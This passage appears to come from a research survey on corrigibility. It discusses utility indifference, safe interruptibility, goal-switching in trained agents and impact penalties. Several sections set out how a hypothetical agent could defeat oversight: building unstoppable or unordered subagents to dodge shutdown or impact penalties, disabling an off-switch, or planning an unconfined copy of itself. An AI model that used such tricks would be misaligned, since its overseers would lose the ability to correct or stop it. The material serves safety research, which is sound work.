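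Armstrong develops one such design in his 2015 paper before turning to indifference. Its agent is unsure which utility function is correct and weights each by its probability. If it gives U_S a 10% probability of being correct, the fixed job is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1000) = −10 and the stoppable job is worth 89.1, so it picks the stoppable job. But an agent like this may try to control what it learns. In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and it can manage either one cake or three deaths. It expects that if it asks, the answer will be cake, so asking is worth 1. Staying unsure and causing three deaths is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

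Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action can change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct, whatever facts one assumes. An agent that meets this condition gains nothing by avoiding the question. He admits that he doesn't know how to build one and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. Soares and colleagues also object that such an agent accepts corrections only within the method its designers gave it for finding the right goal, and would resist attempts to correct the method itself. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist attempts to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

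By 2017, Armstrong had come to see every form of indifference as a single payment to the agent. *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, a post from February of that year, sets the payment equal to what the agent expects under its old reward and policy minus what it expects under the new ones. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), which he wrote with O'Rourke, adds an adjustable number ε:

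payment = V(old reward) − (1 − ε) × V(new reward),

where V is the expected total from the switch onwards. At ε = 0, this is ordinary indifference. For other values, the agent chooses its actions before the switch by the old reward's expected total plus ε times the new one's. Suppose two plans serve the old reward equally well, but one is better for the new reward. With ε above 0, the agent must choose the better one. At exactly 0, it may choose either, and below 0 it chooses the worse one, actively hindering its future self. Ordinary indifference therefore sits right on the boundary between helping and sabotage. The paper notes that an agent at ε = 0 would be fine with deleting itself and handing control to a subagent that pursues the old reward for good.

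A small positive ε is only a limited repair. With the values from the table, the fixed job is worth 100 − 1000ε and the stoppable job 99. At ε = 0.01, the fixed job is worth 90, so the agent picks the stoppable one. At any ε below 0.001, it still picks the fixed job. An ε small enough to leave the pursuit of the old reward undisturbed only breaks ties. If ε is large enough to make the agent give up some of the old reward for a stoppable job, the agent is no longer a pure maximiser of the old reward, and it may neglect its current work for the sake of the next goal. The paper proves that for every positive ε there are rewards for which this happens. In its example, the agent chooses between ε/2 of the old reward and 1 of the new. It takes the second option because that counts for ε.

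There seems to be a further problem that doesn't show up in the paper, because the switch there comes at a fixed time. If people decide whether to make the switch, the agent gains or loses ε times the new reward's expected total when they do. With ε = 0.01 and the fixed job already running, an agent would give up as much as 10 units of reward to avoid the switch. The uncorrected agent might give up far more, but this is still the incentive that indifference was meant to eliminate. *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's list of the proposals he knew, includes an open question about their stability, namely under which of them the AI would decline to press a button that removes its indifference.

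Arbital describes a cruder repair, in which the agent gives U_N a weight of 75% and U_S a weight of 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. The fixed job then scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−1000) = −175 and the stoppable job 74.25, so the agent keeps its subagents stoppable and would give up a good deal of utility to do so. But it still averages U_N only over the outcomes in which nobody presses, so a version of the mechanical arm problem remains. The agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. Olah and Taylor tried to prevent this by having the agent ignore what causes the press when it evaluates each case. The article tentatively suggests that such an agent might treat the actual world as nearly impossible, since it can no longer use the real connection between the button and everything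 else.

### Banning unstoppable subagents

Soares and colleagues also considered subtracting a penalty whenever the agent builds a subagent without a shutdown button, but found this approach generally unsatisfactory. An agent with a reason to resist correction would search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They consider code that runs such a search dangerous, even if everybody expects the search to fail. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element that competes with the heating coil.

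This objection is strongest against an agent that wants to resist. The indifferent agent chose the fixed job only to save 1 unit, so a penalty of 50 is more than enough to change its choice. But the wording of the penalty can still leave gaps. Suppose the agent finds a third way to set up the job, worth 99.5, with a stop command that takes effect only the next morning. The job has a shutdown button, so the penalty doesn't apply, and the agent prefers it to the properly stoppable job at 99. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to its programmers to find such gaps, because saving even half a unit is reason enough to use one.

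Closing the gaps would require a definition of "subagent" that an agent can't get around, even when it would gain from doing so. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong doubts that anybody can write one. He asks whether a corporation is a subagent, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a slow computer. Unclear cases like these are manageable in a catalogue of leftovers, where a person can judge each one, but a utility function has to work without that judgement.

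His best candidate definition is that a subagent reacts to events and plans ahead. One test would be whether a random natural event that should have large effects, such as an approaching meteor, would have small ones because something diverted it. He objects that an agent could get around this definition by building subagents that don't react in the way it describes. The definition can also fail entirely, for instance if an alien on an asteroid will reorganise the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth. In his January 2016 follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem*, he concludes that an imperfect definition merely invites an AI to create a subagent that gets around its limits.

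The same weakness affects restrictions that never mention subagents. If designers tell an AI to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles, it can use those cycles to create a subagent that has no such limit. An AI that is kept in a sealed environment and allowed only to answer questions can stay inside while planning to create an unconfined copy of itself.

One could avoid having to define a subagent by judging the whole state of the world after a button press, as U_S already does in the model. A machine that keeps moving would then count against the agent whether or not it qualifies as a subagent. But somebody still has to write U_S, and Soares and colleagues use the example of a half-finished building to show how hard that is. If the agent drops control of its heavy machinery as soon as it receives the shutdown signal, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle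 everything it has started, parts of it must stay active for hours or days after the signal. The same difficulty arises when the agent is redirected, because some of what it began for part A may be safer to finish than to abandon.

*The subagent problem is really hard* ends by turning to methods that limit an AI's influence on the world, whether it acts directly or through others. These would keep subagents from achieving much, without forbidding them or requiring the AI to destroy them. Armstrong was wary of relying on this, since any remaining subagents could exploit a hole in the definition of influence. He thought the most promising version was an AI that tries to make itself undetectable in the future, because it would aim to erase every trace of its existence, presumably including its subagents. A purchasing agent's traces would also include the order records that the company would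 need to find out what it had bought.

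## Agents trained to take their goal as an input (2015–2022)

While Armstrong and Soares's group were designing utility functions for hypothetical agents, machine learning researchers were training real ones that take their goal as an input. Someone can redirect such an agent just by changing the input, but this only changes what the agent does next, not the processes it has already started. Whether the agent learns to avoid leaving behind processes that pursue the old goal depends on which rewards count during training, and the usual methods don't count any that would teach it this.

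### How the training works

A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards, normally for a single goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks to estimate V(s, g), the value of state s for any goal g in a large set. In a maze of four rooms, they trained a network only on goals in three of the rooms, and it could still guide an agent to goals in the fourth. Researchers call a policy goal-conditioned if it takes both s and g as inputs.

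Such a policy is hard to train if the only reward comes from reaching the goal, because an untrained agent almost never does. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from failures. The program stores each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal that the attempt happened to achieve. If the agent shoots a puck and misses the target, for example, the attempt also counts as a successful shot at the place where the puck stopped. In a test problem where the agent had to flip n bits to match a pattern, a standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits without this relabelling and up to 50 with it.

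In both methods the goal stays fixed for a whole episode, which is one training attempt from start to finish. In one task from *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a robot arm has to hit a puck towards a target beyond its reach. If someone moved the target mid-episode, just after the hit, the policy would receive the new goal at the next step and might move the arm differently, but the puck would keep sliding towards the old target.

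Relabelling also assumes that the goal affects what the agent does but not how its environment responds. A subagent that receives its own copy of the goal in a message fits this assumption, because sending the message is one of the agent's actions. A subagent that reads the agent's current goal from a shared file does not fit, because replaying its work under another goal would wrongly imply that it would have done the same work for that goal. Sharing the file is the simplest way to make a subagent redirectable, but it seems to conflict with relabelling.

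### Which rewards count after a switch

The return is the total reward that training teaches an agent to maximise. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent can start either a fixed subagent, which keeps its original goal, or a redirectable one, which adopts any new goal. The fixed subagent earns a reward of 10 before the point where the goal may change, while the redirectable one earns 9 because checking for a new goal takes time. At that point, the goal changes with probability p; otherwise, the episode ends.

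| What counts after the switch | Return with the fixed subagent | Return with the redirectable subagent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under the new goal, where only the redirectable subagent earns 8 | 10 | 9 + 8p | Redirectable if p is above 1/8 |
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | Fixed |
| Reward under the old goal, where only the fixed subagent earns 8 | 10 + 8p | 9 | Fixed |

The agent can learn to favour the redirectable subagent only if training counts reward under the new goal, and p here is the frequency of goal switches in training. If every training episode has a single goal, p is 0 and the agent learns to start the fixed subagent, even if its users later change its goal every day. Training also usually discounts later rewards. With a discount of 2% per step, a reward of 8 that arrives 100 steps later is worth about 1.06, so p would have to exceed 94% for the agent to favour the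 redirectable subagent.

There is also a technical obstacle. The agent starts the subagent while its input is still the old goal, so training has to credit that action with reward earned later under a different goal. V(s, g) counts only reward for g, so designers would have to treat the goal as a part of the state that can change during an episode.

If designers treat a change of goal as the end of the episode, nothing that happens afterwards counts towards the agent's return. Schaul and colleagues' return similarly stops once the agent reaches its goal. If the goal is to have 100 units of part A in stock, a job that keeps buying after the hundredth unit doesn't lower the agent's return. An agent trained with a cut-off at the goal change picks the fixed subagent, as a utility-indifferent agent would, but the two can choose differently. At 10:55, the indifferent agent preferred to wait until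 14:00 for 120 units. The agent trained with a cut-off at 11:00 would buy 100 units immediately, and it would gain from delaying the switch.

Rewarding the old goal after the switch gives the agent an incentive to entrench it. At p = 1/2, the fixed subagent is worth 14 and the redirectable one 9. Even if fixing the subagent's goal reduced its pre-switch reward from 10 to 6, the agent would still choose to fix it, because 6 + 4 is more than 9. A programmer could create this incentive by accident, by saving the goal at the start of each episode and scoring every later step against it.

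### What the agent does about leftovers after the switch

After a goal switch, leftovers from the old goal are part of the state that the policy receives as input, like prices or delivery times. A policy that maximises its return under the new goal, like the purchasing agent that counted only units of part B, gets no reward simply for clearing them up. It stops a leftover only if leaving it in place would reduce that return by more than stopping it would, so it may not stop even a leftover that draws on the same budget.

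Suppose the purchasing agent's new goal at 11:00 is to have 400 units of part B, at 12 euros each, with payment due at 17:00. Part B will cost 4,800 euros, and by 17:00 the hourly job will have spent almost 3,600 on part A, so the agent's budget of 10,000 euros covers both. If the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, as in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, deleting the job first would add a step and lower its total reward by 1, with no gain in return, so it leaves the job running.

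With a budget of 8,000 euros, the agent would be almost 400 euros short, so it would delete the job. It might protect a leftover job that helped with the new goal, for instance if large orders of part A earned a discount on part B. The agent's choice doesn't depend on how much the company wants the job gone, unless the reward includes that.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to stop a learning agent from learning to avoid human intervention. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the robot's reward for working outdoors, which gives it a reason to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to prefer outdoor work.

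They solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, over time, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

This requires care because an agent that takes interruptions into account may avoid situations where it can be interrupted. Suppose an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by using a second location. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so staying is worth 1.8 and using the second location is worth 2. If an operator forces the agent to take a worthless action at least half the time it is in the second location, using that location is worth at most 1.75. An agent that accounts for this stays where it is, so the operator never gets to interrupt it.

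Whether an algorithm avoids this depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimate for an action a in state s as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over all actions a′ in s′, so the update uses the best next action even if the operator forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. A related algorithm, Sarsa, updates using the action taken next, so forced actions distort its estimates. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. For both algorithms, interruptions must leave the agent enough room to keep exploring.

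The proofs don't cover subagents, but applied to the earlier choice, they imply that a Q-learner chooses the fixed subagent whatever the value of p. This is because it learns the values of a world without interruptions, where the fixed subagent earns 10 and the redirectable one earns 9.

The result could be worse if the operator's button also stops redirectable subagents. Orseau and Armstrong keep interruptions out of the environment by imposing them only on the agent, but a subagent is part of the agent's environment. The agent would see some subagents stop earning reward partway through and would learn to prefer those that ignore the button. This seems to follow from their definitions, although their paper doesn't discuss it.

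The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover cases like a shipment that nobody can recall. Another theorem covers a theoretical agent in a much larger class of environments, including ones where mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent with an optimal one that starts from the same history, so harm the agent has already done doesn't count against it.

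*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the property as one subproblem of corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong come closest to discussing leftover processes and commitments in their conclusion, where they consider an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2:00 every night. The agent should prepare its current tasks so that the pause does little harm, which they suggest "may require a completely different solution".

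### Retargetable training

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) calls a training process retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can change which outcomes the trained agent brings about. This is different from redirectability, because the trained agent may still resist any change of goal.

Their basic example is Pac-Man at a junction. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so an agent that picks the best outcome stays alive under most of them.

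The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose each setting favouring A can be rearranged in n ways that favour B, and no two of these rearrangements give the same setting. Then, among all the rearrangements of any one setting, those favouring B outnumber those favouring A by at least n to 1. The proof is by counting, since each setting that favours A comes with n of its own that favour B. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal, and it covers some agents that choose at random or learn by trial and error. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so, under most settings, will produce agents that keep their options open and seek power.

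The theorem compares settings that don't change, so it doesn't cover cases where the goal changes while the agent is working. It also doesn't establish whether an agent should prefer fixed or redirectable subagents. If a fixed subagent leads to one outcome and a redirectable one lets the agent choose between two others, the choice has the same structure as Pac-Man's, and under most settings the agent prefers the redirectable subagent. But this holds only if the agent decides when to redirect it. If the company decides, the extra options belong to the company, and the count no longer shows what the agent prefers.

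### Experiments that switch the goal partway

More recent experiments suggest that changing the input doesn't reliably redirect even the agent itself. *DeRail* (2026) tested five robot policies by changing a written instruction while the robot was carrying it out. In one set of simulated tasks, one policy, π₀.₅, completed the new task 90% of the time when the instruction changed at step 10, but only 34% of the time when it changed at step 25. In a harder set, its success rate fell from 23% for early changes to below 1% for late ones. *ReSteer* (2026) describes the same pattern and explains that a robot's early positions are often compatible with several tasks, but once it has grasped an object, it is tied to one.

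These policies plan several actions at a time, so some actions for the old instruction are still queued when the new one arrives. *DeRail* discarded these actions at the switch, so the failures come from the policy itself. A deployed robot that kept them might do worse.

The team also trained a policy on the instruction "remain still". When they gave this instruction partway through a task, the policy often failed to stop, and a gripper already close to an object tended to keep moving towards it, probably because a gripper near an object almost always goes on to grasp it in the training demonstrations. To correct this, the team also computed what the policy would do under competing instructions and pushed its action away from those. When the instruction changed between steps 15 and 21 in the harder tasks, this correction raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 6% to 55%. Language-model agents can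 have a similar problem. Most of those in *Inherited Goal Drift* identified a reversed goal correctly but then failed to stick to it.

Training can include goal switches from the start. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) describes a policy for a robot hand that learns by following recorded movements. Each time the hand reaches a subgoal in training, the target has a 10% chance of jumping to a different recording. This is meant to teach the policy to handle transitions. The hand has to redirect only its own movement.

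Rewarding an agent for accepting a new goal can also lead it to seek the change. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) trained agents in a grid world to pick ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted the agents to accept such updates without seeking or avoiding them. A large reward for each update came fairly close, but an agent trained this way often ignored a ripe fruit next to it and went after supervised fruit to get updated. A reward that Hudson designed to remove the incentives to seek or avoid updates worked better. Neither agent could start anything that would keep picking unripe fruit after the update.

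## Impact penalties and the subagents that escape them (2017–2020)

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward by an amount that grows with how much the agent changes the world relative to some baseline. This gives the agent a reason to consider the effects of any other processes it starts. Armstrong turned to the idea in 2015 because it seemed to cover subagents without requiring a definition of them. Over the next few years researchers developed several such penalties, and in 2020 Armstrong showed that an agent able to build a subagent can get around most versions of them.

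### Measuring impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u is its utility for the task, R is the size of its impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put a ceiling on u that is fairly easy to get close to, so that the AI can't make up for a huge impact with a huge gain in u.

To measure R, they describe the world by millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let X mean that the AI is successfully switched on, and let V be one possible set of values for all the variables. Then

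R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|.

They call this approach "twenty billion questions". The AI keeps R low by acting so that, as far as it can predict, the variables turn out much as they would have if it had never been switched on. To make that alternative possible, the designers send the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. Effects that the AI can't foresee hardly count. If it makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then swings a close election, R stays small even though the effect is large. But an AI that was gathering serious power would probably disturb some of the variables early on.

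The weight μ is hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that one small reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value, because the mere news that the AI had acted could affect economic policy or the development of later AI systems.

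Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent receives

r(s, a) − β d(s₁; s₁′)

at each step, where r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state after the action, s₁′ is the baseline state and d measures how far apart the two are. The weight β lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette, which is worth a lot, but not break a vase to save a few steps.

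Their measure d, called relative reachability, concerns the options that an action closes off. The reachability of a state y from a state x is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor below 1. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s₁; s₁′) = average over all states y of max(reach(s₁′; y) − reach(s₁; y), 0).

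An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. In one of the paper's gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Neither choice lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so a penalty based only on whether it can do so is the same for both. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more because that push makes more states unreachable.

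Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and measures how much an action a changes its ability to maximise each of them, compared with doing nothing (written ∅):

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ is a weight and the penalty is first scaled by the agent's overall ability.

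This design is meant to make later redirection easier. Turner and colleagues describe a game in which designers write a reward function, watch the agent make mistakes, correct the function and repeat. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting its reward won't bring the equipment back. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the corrected one. In their gridworlds, the method worked with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary functions. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later extended it to large environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent using a single random function avoided many side effects with a modest loss in task performance.

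Unlike relative reachability, attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues argue that a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent about to be shut down from hiding in the factory, because hiding leaves it better able to pursue almost any goal than being switched off would.

### Choosing the baseline

A penalty's effect depends at least as much on the baseline. The simplest choice is the starting state, but then the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has a reason to push the dish off the belt, a behavior the researchers call interference.

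The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with one where the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt, the vase breaks in the baseline world, and the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

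Turner and colleagues therefore proposed the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that step only. The penalty applies once for each action, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards, and doing nothing is never penalized.

The drawback is that the agent can avoid the penalty by starting something and waiting. If it puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the fall. Similarly, when the purchasing agent schedules its hourly job at 9:05, the company's stock is unchanged at 9:06. From then on, the job exists whether or not the agent acts, so a penalty on changes in stock never applies to the job's purchases.

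Measuring ability instead of stock doesn't solve this problem by itself. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent is shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and γ is 0.996. The agent can get about 250 units of future reward if it disables the switch and none if it doesn't, but the penalty for disabling it is only 1. The penalty is this small because Q(s, ∅) assumes that the agent does nothing now and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, so it would disable the switch one step later anyway. The version of their agent that learned without a model of its environment failed this test.

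Both groups responded with inaction rollouts, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a while, and compares this with doing nothing from the outset. The vase eventually breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later time, nine steps into the episode in their experiments, which misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues average over all future steps, giving less weight to more distant ones. With a long enough rollout, the purchasing agent would be penalized at 9:05 for everything the hourly job was going to buy.

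However, rollouts create a new problem. On a winding road, a car will crash if the agent driving it doesn't turn at each bend. Each turn therefore leads to a very different outcome from the rollout in which the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized at every bend for staying on the road.

### A subagent that waits two turns

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong gave the fullest account of how a subagent gets around these penalties. His gridworld contains an agent, three parts that it can assemble into a subagent, a blue button and a red button. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The red button defines a single auxiliary goal, which gives the same reward the first time any robot steps on that button.

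If the agent is d moves from the red button, the most it can get from the auxiliary goal is γ^d. With γ = 0.9, this attainable value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, at the start, when the agent is 8 moves away, and 0.90 when it is one move away. The short corridor to the blue button leads past the red one, so an agent that takes it raises its attainable value by 0.47 and is penalized for the increase. The designers want the agent to take a long, winding corridor that keeps it at least 8 moves from the red button.

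Armstrong begins with the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, and imagines the red button within a couple of moves of the agent. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The quickest way to press the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable value doesn't change and it pays nothing.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the agent would like done. In those two turns, the agent could reach the red button without any help or hindrance, so it still pays nothing.
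3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on, which again leaves its attainable value unchanged.
4. From then on, the agent does nothing. Its action is now the same as the baseline action, so the penalty is zero by definition.

After two turns, the subagent can go anywhere and do anything, and the penalty stays at zero. The same approach works when the red button is further away, but the subagent then needs a conditional program. If the agent ever heads for the button, the subagent must help or hinder it just enough to keep the agent's attainable value constant. The agent never heads there, so the subagent never has to intervene.

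An earlier post by Armstrong, *Appendix*, makes the danger clearer. A corridor has teleporters in alcoves along one side, and a robot that reaches one gains the power to teleport anywhere. The penalised agent zigzags down the corridor so it is always two moves from the nearest teleporter. If it can build a subagent, it stays where it is while the subagent walks straight into a teleporter.

The argument doesn't depend on how the penalty measures impact. Armstrong points out in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that an agent that does nothing is always in its own stepwise baseline state, so even the "twenty billion questions" measure would give a penalty of zero. This is strictly true only in a world without chance, because chance can make two runs of the same inaction turn out differently.

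Inaction rollouts prevent some of this. If the agent really will do nothing from now on, the rollout correctly predicts what the subagent will do, so the subagent cannot behave well in the prediction and badly in reality. A rollout that assumes some other policy allows this mismatch. The agent can write a program such as "preserve the agent's ability as long as it follows the assumed policy, and otherwise do as you please", then immediately depart from that policy. Armstrong corrected an error in his first version of this passage after a reader spotted it.

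One commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought inaction rollouts might be enough if designers chose the auxiliary goals well. For example, a goal could reward every state except the one just before the agent builds its subagent. If the agent builds nothing and stays still, the world remains in that state. If it builds the subagent, the subagent soon changes the state, so the two rollouts differ and the agent is penalized.

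Armstrong replied that the designers also need to show that this incurs a larger penalty than the alternatives. They have to set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something useful, and a subagent with very precise control over the auxiliary goals might do the job with a smaller penalty than any harmless method. He also observed that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the agent creates the subagent, so the question becomes what the inaction baseline can do.

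### Why the agent gives up control

Nothing in the gridworld moves unless a robot moves it, so the inaction baseline is always the starting position, where the agent's attainable value was 0.43. If the designers penalise only increases in this value, the agent can build a subagent and send it through the short corridor to stand right beside the red button. The agent is still 8 moves from the button, so its attainable value is still 0.43 and it receives no penalty. Walking there itself would have led to a penalty of 0.47.

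This works only if the agent can't give the subagent orders. If the agent could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, the agent could have the red button pressed in one move, and its attainable value would be 0.90, the same as if it were standing in the subagent's place. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to build subagents that ignore its orders, so a company that redirected the agent couldn't rely on it to pass the new goal on to them.

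The utility-indifferent agent in the earlier shutdown model gave up the ability to stop its subagents only because keeping that ability took extra work. Here, the agent would accept a penalty to get rid of that control. The effect could be strong in some layouts. If the designers remove a one-way door next to the blue button, the blue button comes within easy reach of the red one, and the agent incurs penalties whichever corridor it takes. Sending an uncontrolled subagent to press the blue button then carries the lowest total penalty, even if building the subagent adds a small one.

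Extending the penalty to the subagent's abilities would require designers to say what counts as a subagent, the problem Armstrong had already failed to solve for shutdown. The reason to extend it is that the subagent, standing beside the red button, could turn south, and the agent could have programmed it to do so. Armstrong shows the difficulty by replacing the subagent with a boulder, which the agent might roll down the short corridor and onto the blue button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. But a subagent with a fixed program can't turn south either, because its program determines where it goes, much as momentum determines where the boulder goes.

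The subagent is still restricted in one way. If it is going to step on the red button, the agent could get the button's reward just by waiting, so the agent's attainable value rises as the subagent approaches, and the agent is penalised. The penalty now limits what actually happens instead of what the agent is able to do, which Armstrong describes as attainable utility preservation turning into twenty billion questions. This limit is easier to satisfy. For example, if the auxiliary goal gives a reward only when a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns, the subagent can avoid the penalty by pausing there for one extra turn as it crosses. The agent couldn't do this itself without a penalty, because being near the button makes it able to stay for an odd number of turns.

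A penalty on losses of ability works much better. In a variation of the gridworld, the agent has to give its own legs to the subagent. Without legs, the agent can't reach the red button, so its attainable value drops to zero and it is penalized for the loss. It can avoid this by building a subagent that still obeys its orders, since it could then send the subagent to the red button. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to keep control of the subagent.

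If the penalty counts both gains and losses, as in attainable utility preservation, the agent needs a subagent that it controls to the right degree. The subagent might stay near the red button and promise to press it on request, but only after a delay that keeps the attainable value at 0.43. Armstrong compares this to someone who wants to carry little cash but still be able to get more, so they spend their cash and keep a bank card.

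This asymmetry arises because the agent and the subagent, working together, can achieve at least as much as the agent can while the subagent follows its program. In the short corridor, the pair could reach an attainable value of 0.90 and the agent only 0.43. A penalty for falling below the baseline limits the pair as well as the agent, because the pair can't fall further below it than the agent does. But when the penalty is for rising above the baseline, the pair can rise far above it while the agent doesn't rise at all. Armstrong proves this for all penalties of this form.

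His conclusions for the three measures are below. "Neutralise" means that building a subagent frees the agent from the restriction the penalty was meant to impose.

| Penalty | What counts against the agent | Can it build a subagent without penalty? | Does this neutralise the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world, whoever makes them | Yes | Yes | No |
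| Relative reachability | Losses of the agent's own ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Gains and losses of the agent's own ability | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong considers the damage worse for attainable utility preservation, because its main purpose was to stop an agent from becoming powerful. Relative reachability was meant to keep options open, and still does under the inaction baseline.

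He also argues that subagents are only the clearest example of a general weakness. Any penalty based on what the agent could do in the future gives it a reason to limit its own abilities. In the original gridworld, an agent that stopped itself from turning while it walked could take the short corridor. It would pass beside the red button but be unable to step on it, so its attainable value would stay low. A penalty that covered every subagent would still miss this kind of self-restriction.

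All of this is reasoning about an illustrated example, and nobody seems to have trained an agent that found the trick by itself. The agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds couldn't have found it, because they could only move in four directions or do nothing. Such reasoning can go wrong. In a 2021 interview with Krakovna on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, said he had once worked out what relative reachability would do in an example, written it down and later realised he was completely wrong. But the core of the argument about the stepwise baseline is hard to dispute, since the formula gives zero whenever the agent does nothing.

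### Turner's reply

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner wrote that an agent could make its measured power stop tracking its actual power, and that he saw solving this as the main open challenge in impact measurement. In February 2020, three days after the illustrated gridworld appeared, he published a revised penalty intended for superhuman agents.

He reasoned that the auxiliary goals were the weak point. An agent wants power in order to achieve its own goal, and it can become much better at that without becoming any better at pressing a red button. He therefore dropped the auxiliary goals and measured the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. If V(s) is the most reward it could expect from state s onwards, the revised penalty for an action a is

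λ × max(0, E[V(next state) | a] − E[V(next state) | ∅]) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

The numerator is how much more able the action leaves the agent than doing nothing would, and it no longer counts losses in ability. It also excludes the reward the agent earns in the current step, so the agent can make progress without being penalized as long as its prospects don't improve. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, which keeps the penalty from fading as the agent becomes more powerful.

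Turner expected this revision to defeat Armstrong's trick. To keep the penalty at zero, a subagent would have to stop the agent from getting better at its own goal, which seemed to remove the reason for building the subagent. He also reran the off-switch test. An agent that learned without a model disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less under the original penalty, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the revised one.

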